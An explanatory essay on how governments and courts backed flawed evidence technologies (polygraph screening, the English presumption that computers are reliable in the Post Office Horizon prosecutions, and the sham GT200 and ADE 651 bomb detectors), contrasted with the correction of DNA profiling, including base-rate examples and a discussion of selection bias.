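In 1988 Congress passed the Employee Polygraph Protection Act, which banned most private employers from using polygraphs. The act made exceptions for a few businesses, such as security firms, and for some theft investigations. Congress's own research office had reported in 1983 that very little evidence supported using polygraphs to screen job applicants. Workers had also complained. Mother Jones' *Lie Detector Roulette* (2002) cites Senate testimony that an estimated 400,000 people a year suffered at work after wrongly failing a test.

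Congress exempted federal, state and local government from the ban entirely. Supporters of the exemption argued, correctly, that one disloyal employee can do far more damage at an intelligence agency than at a shop. That makes missing a spy more harmful, but it doesn't make the test more accurate. The law also bans the test for shop applicants, even though failing it is better evidence of wrongdoing for them than for government employees screened for spying. If 100 of every 1,000 shop applicants would steal, about 36% of those who fail at the first threshold in the table would be thieves, while only 0.5% of the government employees who fail are spies.

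Agencies can argue more convincingly that the polygraph is useful even if it can't detect lies reliably, because people who believe it works may confess or decide not to apply. The panel accepted that the test could have this value. But the value depends on people's belief in the test, so an agency that publicly admitted the test's weakness would lose some of the benefit. Officials therefore have a reason to keep vouching for the polygraph whatever the evidence shows.

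Congress told the Energy Department, which runs the American nuclear weapons laboratories, to take the 2003 report into account, as the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009) explains. In 2006 the department stopped giving polygraph tests without a specific reason, except to some people it chose at random. Other agencies mostly continued testing. In 2010 Congress required the border agency to test all applicants for its law-enforcement jobs. The CIA and the FBI still test applicants and staff, and in 2025 the FBI used polygraphs to look for employees who had leaked information to journalists.

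### The presumption that computers work properly

English courts have long presumed that mechanical instruments, such as speedometers, were working properly unless evidence shows otherwise. In 1984 Parliament made an exception for computers. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act, a prosecutor who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the record.

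The safeguard was easy to satisfy, since a signed certificate from someone responsible for the computer was usually enough. In 1993 the country's highest court allowed a store detective to vouch for a shop's tills, although she had no technical training.

The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, concluded that section 69 "serves no useful purpose", according to the Law Gazette. Its practical reasons were that it was becoming hard to find anyone who could vouch for a large network, and that the section did nothing about wrongly entered data. The commission also relied on a law professor's view that most computer errors are either immediately obvious or caused by wrong data, though it had very little evidence for this.

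Parliament repealed the section in 1999. Green (2023) explains in *Computer says guilty* that the old presumption then applied to computers again, so the defendant had to show that the computer was at fault. The Post Office supported the repeal, according to Computer Weekly.

#### How the presumption worked in the Horizon prosecutions

The Post Office was then installing Horizon, an accounting system made by Fujitsu, in its branches. Self-employed subpostmasters ran most of them. If Horizon showed more cash than a branch held, the Post Office demanded the difference from the subpostmaster and often prosecuted. It prosecuted 736 people over 15 years, according to Global Relay's *Pressure grows to rethink UK legal stance on computer evidence*. Mayer Brown's *Technology in disputes* (2025) reports more than 900 convictions between 1999 and 2015, including cases brought by other authorities.

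In a prosecution based on Horizon's figures, the court could accept them without proof that Horizon worked. The defendant then needed evidence of a fault, but Fujitsu and the Post Office held the error records. A subpostmaster who couldn't say what had gone wrong had trouble persuading a court to order the release of those records. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, asked repeatedly for more of Horizon's records before her trial in 2010. The judge let the trial go ahead, a jury convicted her of theft, and she went to prison while pregnant. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* points out that subpostmasters had neither the computing nor the accounting skills to find the faults themselves.

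The presumption may have mattered less than this account suggests. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* notes that, as far as its author knows, nobody quoted the presumption in a subpostmaster's case. Misra's jury also heard from expert witnesses on both sides. The presumption probably did most of its harm before trial, by letting the Post Office prepare a prosecution without first checking whether Horizon was right.

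The presumption seemed reasonable because Horizon handled most transactions correctly, but courts saw only the branches with a shortfall. Suppose that in one year, out of 10,000 branches, a software fault creates a large false shortfall at 10 and theft creates a real one at 20. A third of the large shortfalls are then false, even though the software was right at 99.9% of branches. As with the polygraph, a small overall error rate becomes a large one among the few people flagged.

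#### The judgments of 2019 and 2021

By 2004 an independent expert had found the Horizon installation at a Lancashire branch defective, and the Post Office settled the case. Computer Weekly published the stories of seven subpostmasters in 2009. In 2013 one of the Post Office's lawyers warned it that a Fujitsu engineer had given expert evidence for the prosecution without disclosing bugs he knew about.

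The official account changed only after 555 subpostmasters sued the Post Office together. The lawsuit gave their expert access to Fujitsu's error records, which individual defendants had never had. On 16 December 2019 the High Court judge Peter Fraser rejected the Post Office's denials, which he compared to maintaining that the earth is flat. He found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls and that the early version of the system was not remotely robust.

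In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions. It found that the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon's reliability properly or to disclose what it knew, and that the prosecutions were an abuse of process. Most other people with convictions had not yet appealed, and some no longer trusted the courts. In January 2024 millions of people watched a television drama about the scandal. By 24 May Parliament had passed an Act that quashed most of the remaining convictions. Ministers accepted that the Act might clear some guilty people, but thought this better than leaving innocent people to appeal one by one.

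#### Reform up to late 2026

The 2024 Act dealt with the convictions but did not change the presumption. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (January 2025) asked for evidence on possible reforms. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a group of academics who study AI in criminal justice, responded by proposing three tiers of scrutiny for software evidence, with the burden of proof on the prosecution.

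The call for evidence closed on 15 April 2025. In February 2026 Shami Chakrabarti, a Labour member of the House of Lords, proposed restoring section 69. In March she replaced that proposal with a clause that would have abolished the presumption. Under it, courts would have admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records that she withdrew the clause on 10 March after talks with the justice minister. James Arbuthnot, a Conservative member who has long campaigned for the subpostmasters, said the minister seemed determined to act through the rules of criminal procedure instead.

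The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, a group of judges and lawyers, writes those rules. Its *20 March 2026 minutes* (2026), from a meeting ten days after the debate, don't mention computer evidence, but say that a large review of the criminal courts would occupy the committee for some months. In June the committee made *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, most of which took effect on 5 October. These amend Parts 18 and 24, but not the parts between them on expert and hearsay evidence. The presumption therefore still appears to be in force, seven years after Fraser's judgment.

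The main argument against reform is that it could slow down the courts. Nearly every prosecution now includes some computer evidence, such as text messages or a breath test, and the New Law Journal notes that a change could affect how quickly courts complete cases, including rape cases. Drawing on a letter the minister had sent him that day, Arbuthnot replied that France, Germany and India all require more proof of reliability, and that their criminal courts still function.

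A reform could also focus on complex systems. U.S. Courts (2025) describes a proposed American rule that would hold machine output to the same standard as an expert's opinion if nobody testifies to its reliability, but would exempt simple scientific instruments. Any reform will have to address a question raised by Beeban Kidron, an independent member of the Lords: how can people dispute a machine's output without proper access to the system that produced it? She thought this more urgent now that AI systems can produce plausible but false information.

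Restoring the safeguard in section 69 might not be enough. Before Horizon, some branches used an accounting program called Capture, which also had faults. Section 69 was in force when subpostmasters were convicted on Capture's figures in the 1990s, and it evidently did not help them much. The first of these cases has now reached the Court of Appeal. Flinders (2026), in *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'*, reported in June that an influential group had told the Post Office, which was opposing the appeal, that there was a clear case that the Capture convictions were unsafe.

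### The ADE 651 and GT200 bomb detectors

The ADE 651 and the GT200 did not work at all, so officials could not defend them as imperfect but useful, as they could the polygraph and the computer presumption. Each device was a plastic handle with an aerial on a hinge. Their British sellers claimed that the aerial would swing towards explosives or drugs, even at a great distance. The operator actually moved it by tilting their hand slightly, usually without noticing, as people do with a dowsing rod. The Nation's *Court dismisses fraud case over bogus GT200 bomb detectors* reports that Thailand's science agency opened some GT200s and found two pieces of plastic and no circuits.

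Governments endorsed the bomb detectors mainly by buying them. Prateepchaikul's *Is GT200 a bogus bomb detector like ADE-651?* reports that Iraq spent about $85 million on the ADE 651. Reuters' *Government halts purchase of British-made bomb detector* reports that Thailand had 535 GT200s by early 2010, at $27,000 to $36,000 each. The total was therefore between $14 million and $19 million. An army's purchase also reassures other buyers, who tend to assume that soldiers would not trust their lives to a useless device.

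The BBC reported in 2011 that British soldiers had shown the GT200 at arms fairs abroad, and that the trade department had helped its maker to sell in Mexico and the Philippines. Foreign buyers who met a British soldier beside the device had little way of knowing that an export-promotion team has no duty to find out whether a product works.

Good evidence against this kind of device already existed. In 2002 an American national laboratory published a double-blind test of a very similar detector, the MOLE, which did no better than chance. In a double-blind test, neither the operator nor anyone else present knows where the sample is. When Thailand was planning its own test, the blog Sniffex Questions (2010) warned that an observer who knows the hiding place may give it away.

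#### The Thai test

Thai soldiers credited the GT200 with many successes until late 2009, when it missed a car bomb that killed one person and injured dozens. It failed to prevent another attack two weeks later, according to Thai PBS World's *GT200*. In January 2010 British police arrested James McCormick, who sold the ADE 651, and Britain banned exports of the device to Iraq and Afghanistan.

The Thai government then asked scientists to test the GT200. On 14 February they hid explosives in one of four boxes 20 times and asked the operators to find them. The operators chose correctly four times. Guessing would give five correct answers on average, and four or fewer about 41% of the time. Twenty trials were enough to test such a strong claim, because a detector that found the right box even half the time would do this badly in only 0.6% of such tests.

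Two days later the prime minister, Abhisit Vejjajiva, announced the result and ended new purchases, but he did not ban the detectors already in use. According to the Bangkok Post's *Government bombs out*, security forces kept using them in the south, where troops worried that relying on the readings put them in danger. Human Rights Watch's *Thailand stop using discredited explosives detector* (2010) reported that the army had detained large numbers of alleged insurgents based on GT200 readings.

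The operators' experience helps explain why the test did not persuade everyone. Isranews' *In praise of GT200 bomb detector* describes a sergeant who said the detector would not work properly if he was hungry or needed the toilet. He said it failed him one night but gave an impressive result the next, after he had eaten and slept well. Someone who accepts that explanation can blame every failure on the operator and still count each success as evidence that the device works. In 2012 the defence minister and the supreme commander were still publicly defending the GT200, according to the Bangkok Post.

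#### The prosecutions

A British jury convicted McCormick of fraud in April 2013, and the judge sentenced him to ten years in prison. Gary Bolton, who sold the GT200, received seven years that August. Iraqi police still used the ADE 651 at checkpoints until July 2016, when a truck bomb killed some 300 people in Baghdad and the prime minister ordered them to stop. Corruption had probably helped keep the device in use, since an Iraqi general who had championed it went to prison for taking bribes.

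Thai courts had more trouble convicting suppliers, because a supplier that believes its useless product works isn't guilty of fraud. One court cleared a company that had sold eight GT200s to the armed forces, for lack of evidence that its executives knew the devices were faulty. In 2021 and 2022 the army paid 10,000 baht each to have 757 of the devices tested again, according to The Nation's *NSTDA explains its THB7.57m test fee for bogus GT-200 bomb detectors* (2022). A test with four boxes had shown more than eleven years earlier that the devices didn't work.

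### DNA profiling

DNA profiling also began with strong claims and official support. Alec Jeffreys developed it at the University of Leicester in 1984. Two years later, English police asked him to confirm a 17-year-old's confession to one of two murders. The test instead cleared the teenager of both and showed that one man had probably committed them. In 1988 the real murderer, Colin Pitchfork, became the first person convicted of murder with the help of DNA.

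American courts began to admit DNA evidence in the late 1980s, often after hearing only the prosecution's experts. That changed in 1989 with the case of José Castro, who was accused of two murders in New York. A private laboratory reported that blood on his watch matched one of the victims. Scientists for the defence examined the laboratory's raw results and found serious errors. Experts for both sides then met without the lawyers and agreed that the results were not good enough to show a match. The judge excluded the match but would have let the jury hear that the blood was not Castro's own.

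Castro later pleaded guilty and said that the blood was the victim's. The laboratory's claim was therefore true, but its evidence had not supported that claim, and the judge was right to exclude the evidence given what he knew.

#### The dispute over coincidental matches

Laboratories also disagreed with their critics about how often two people would match by chance. A DNA profile records the two variants, one inherited from each parent, that a person has at each of several places in their DNA. If a person has two different variants at one place, and each makes up 5% of the variants found there in the population, the chance that an unrelated person has the same pair is 2 × 0.05 × 0.05, or one in 200. If four such places are independent, a laboratory can multiply the four chances and report that one person in 1.6 billion would match.

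In 1991 the geneticists Richard Lewontin and Daniel Hartl objected that the variants at different places in a person's DNA might not be independent. People often have children with others of similar ancestry, so someone with one variant that is common in their community may be more likely to have others. Multiplying the variants' frequencies would then make a coincidental match look rarer than it is. Other geneticists replied that the effect was small, but neither side had enough data at the time to prove its case.

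The National Research Council's first report, *DNA Technology in Forensic Science* (1992), recommended caution until better data were available. Under its interim rule, laboratories would treat every variant as having a frequency of at least 10%. In the example, the chance of a match rises from one in 200 to one in 50 at one place, and from one in 1.6 billion to one in 6.25 million at all four. The rule made the evidence look much weaker, though it was still strong. The report also called for regular tests of laboratories' competence and for outside accreditation.

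Many geneticists thought the 10% rule arbitrary, and some courts rejected DNA evidence because the experts disagreed. Over the next few years, researchers measured the variants in many more populations and found that the differences between groups mattered much less than the critics had feared. In 1994 Eric Lander, who had been a defence expert in the Castro case, and Bruce Budowle of the FBI declared the dispute over in a joint article in *Nature*.

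The Research Council's second report, *The Evaluation of Forensic DNA Evidence* (1996), dropped the 10% rule and recommended multiplying the frequencies of the variants, with a small correction for shared ancestry. The correction matters most when a person has inherited the same variant from both parents. If the variant has a frequency of 5%, the correction raises the estimated frequency of having two copies from 0.25% to about 0.30%.

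#### Laboratory errors and the standards that followed

A figure like one in 1.6 billion doesn't include the chance that the laboratory mixed up two samples. In an early blind test in California, two of three laboratories each reported a false match among about 50 samples. If a laboratory makes such a mistake even once in 1,000 cases, a false match is far more likely to result from a mistake than from coincidence. The 1996 report therefore recommended keeping part of each sample, where possible, so that another laboratory could repeat the test.

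A 1994 law required the FBI to set quality standards for DNA testing, which took effect in 1998. They require DNA analysts to take outside competence tests twice a year and laboratories to undergo regular audits. In 2015 the FBI found mistakes in population data that laboratories had used since 1999. It published corrections and told the laboratories, although it expected the corrections to make little difference.

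The standards did not settle every use of DNA. A sample from one person is fairly easy to interpret, but a mixture from several people is much harder, and experts still disagree about the software that interprets mixtures. A court that accepts DNA evidence in general still has to ask whether the method works for the particular sample.

### Why DNA profiling went better

| | The claim | Official backing | Decisive evidence | Time from contrary evidence to official change | What forced the change |
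|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polygraph | It can pick out liars among applicants and staff | Government hiring and security rules | Scientific reviews in 1983 and 2003 | Five years for private employers and three for the Energy Department; other agencies still use it | Workers' complaints and Congress |
| Computer presumption | A computer was working unless there is evidence that it wasn't | A rule of evidence | Horizon's error records, examined in court in 2019 | Over 15 years to the first judgment; no change yet to the rule | A joint lawsuit, then a television drama |
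| Bomb detectors | An aerial can find explosives at a distance | State purchases and British help with exports | Blind tests in 2002 and 2010 | Eight years to the British export ban; Iraq took six more | Journalists, police and a bombing |
| DNA profiling | A match by coincidence is extremely unlikely | Acceptance by courts and the FBI | Population data gathered in the early 1990s | Seven years from the Castro case to the 1996 report | Defence experts and sceptical judges |

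Open data clearly helped correct earlier claims about DNA evidence. Lewontin and Hartl could challenge the FBI's figures, and other geneticists could then collect their own. In a 1990 case, however, a court had to order the FBI to give data to the defence. Horizon's error records stayed private until 2019, and the safety regulator NHTSA withheld its data on Tesla's Autosteer for nearly two years after the first request.

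Some government bodies kept using disputed technologies despite published findings and blind tests. The Research Council published its polygraph findings in full in 2003, but most agencies ignored them. The Thai army kept using the GT200 after it clearly failed a blind test.

In both cases, the people with reason to object could not stop the official use. A job applicant who fails a polygraph usually cannot challenge the science in court, and a villager at a Thai checkpoint had even less chance to object. A defendant facing DNA evidence had a lawyer, sometimes an expert, and a judge who could exclude the result. An American court used the same power in 1923 to exclude evidence from an early lie detector. Polygraph results are still rare in American trials, where opponents can challenge them, but agencies that did not face such challenges kept using the test.

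The subpostmasters also had lawyers and judges, but a right to challenge is of limited use without access to the evidence. Passengers on the Boeing 737 MAX and patients with PIP implants had neither that right nor that access when they relied on official checks.

It was easier for the FBI to admit mistakes about DNA than it would have been for Thailand's generals to admit theirs about the GT200. The FBI could correct its calculations, tighten its laboratory procedures and go on using DNA, because the method basically worked. The generals would have had to say that they had spent millions on empty plastic cases and sent soldiers to search for bombs with them. The FBI was much slower to admit mistakes about comparing hairs under a microscope. Only in 2015 did it acknowledge that its examiners had overstated such evidence in at least 90% of the trial transcripts it had reviewed. By then, DNA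 tests had shown that some of the people convicted were innocent.

DNA profiling is the one case with open data, outside challenges and willing officials, but it is also the one in which the technology worked, so it is hard to say how much of its success was due to good procedures. Good procedures may have corrected the claim quickly, or the claim may have needed less correction. The early errors do suggest procedures mattered. Without the challenge in the Castro case, laboratories would have had less reason to improve, and the method could have kept its good reputation while its errors sent some innocent people to prison.

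#### The bias in a list of famous failures

Four cases are too few to show how long governments usually take to correct a mistake, and these four are not typical. People remember Horizon and the bomb detectors because the errors lasted so long and did so much harm. If an agency withdraws a bad approval after three months, there is no public inquiry, and the mistake is less likely to be remembered.

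Suppose governments endorse 1,000 claims and 100 of them are wrong. Officials correct 90 of those within a year, and the other ten take more than a decade. A historian who collects well-known scandals will find mostly the ten slow corrections and none of the 900 sound endorsements. The historian may then conclude that corrections usually take more than a decade, although nine out of ten were made within a year.

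This comparison is also biased in the opposite direction, because it omits mistakes that nobody has discovered. A government may still rely on a test that is as poor as the GT200 but whose failures are harder to notice, and such a case would not appear here. A better estimate would start from a complete register of official decisions and follow every entry, as researchers have begun to do with recalls of medical AI.
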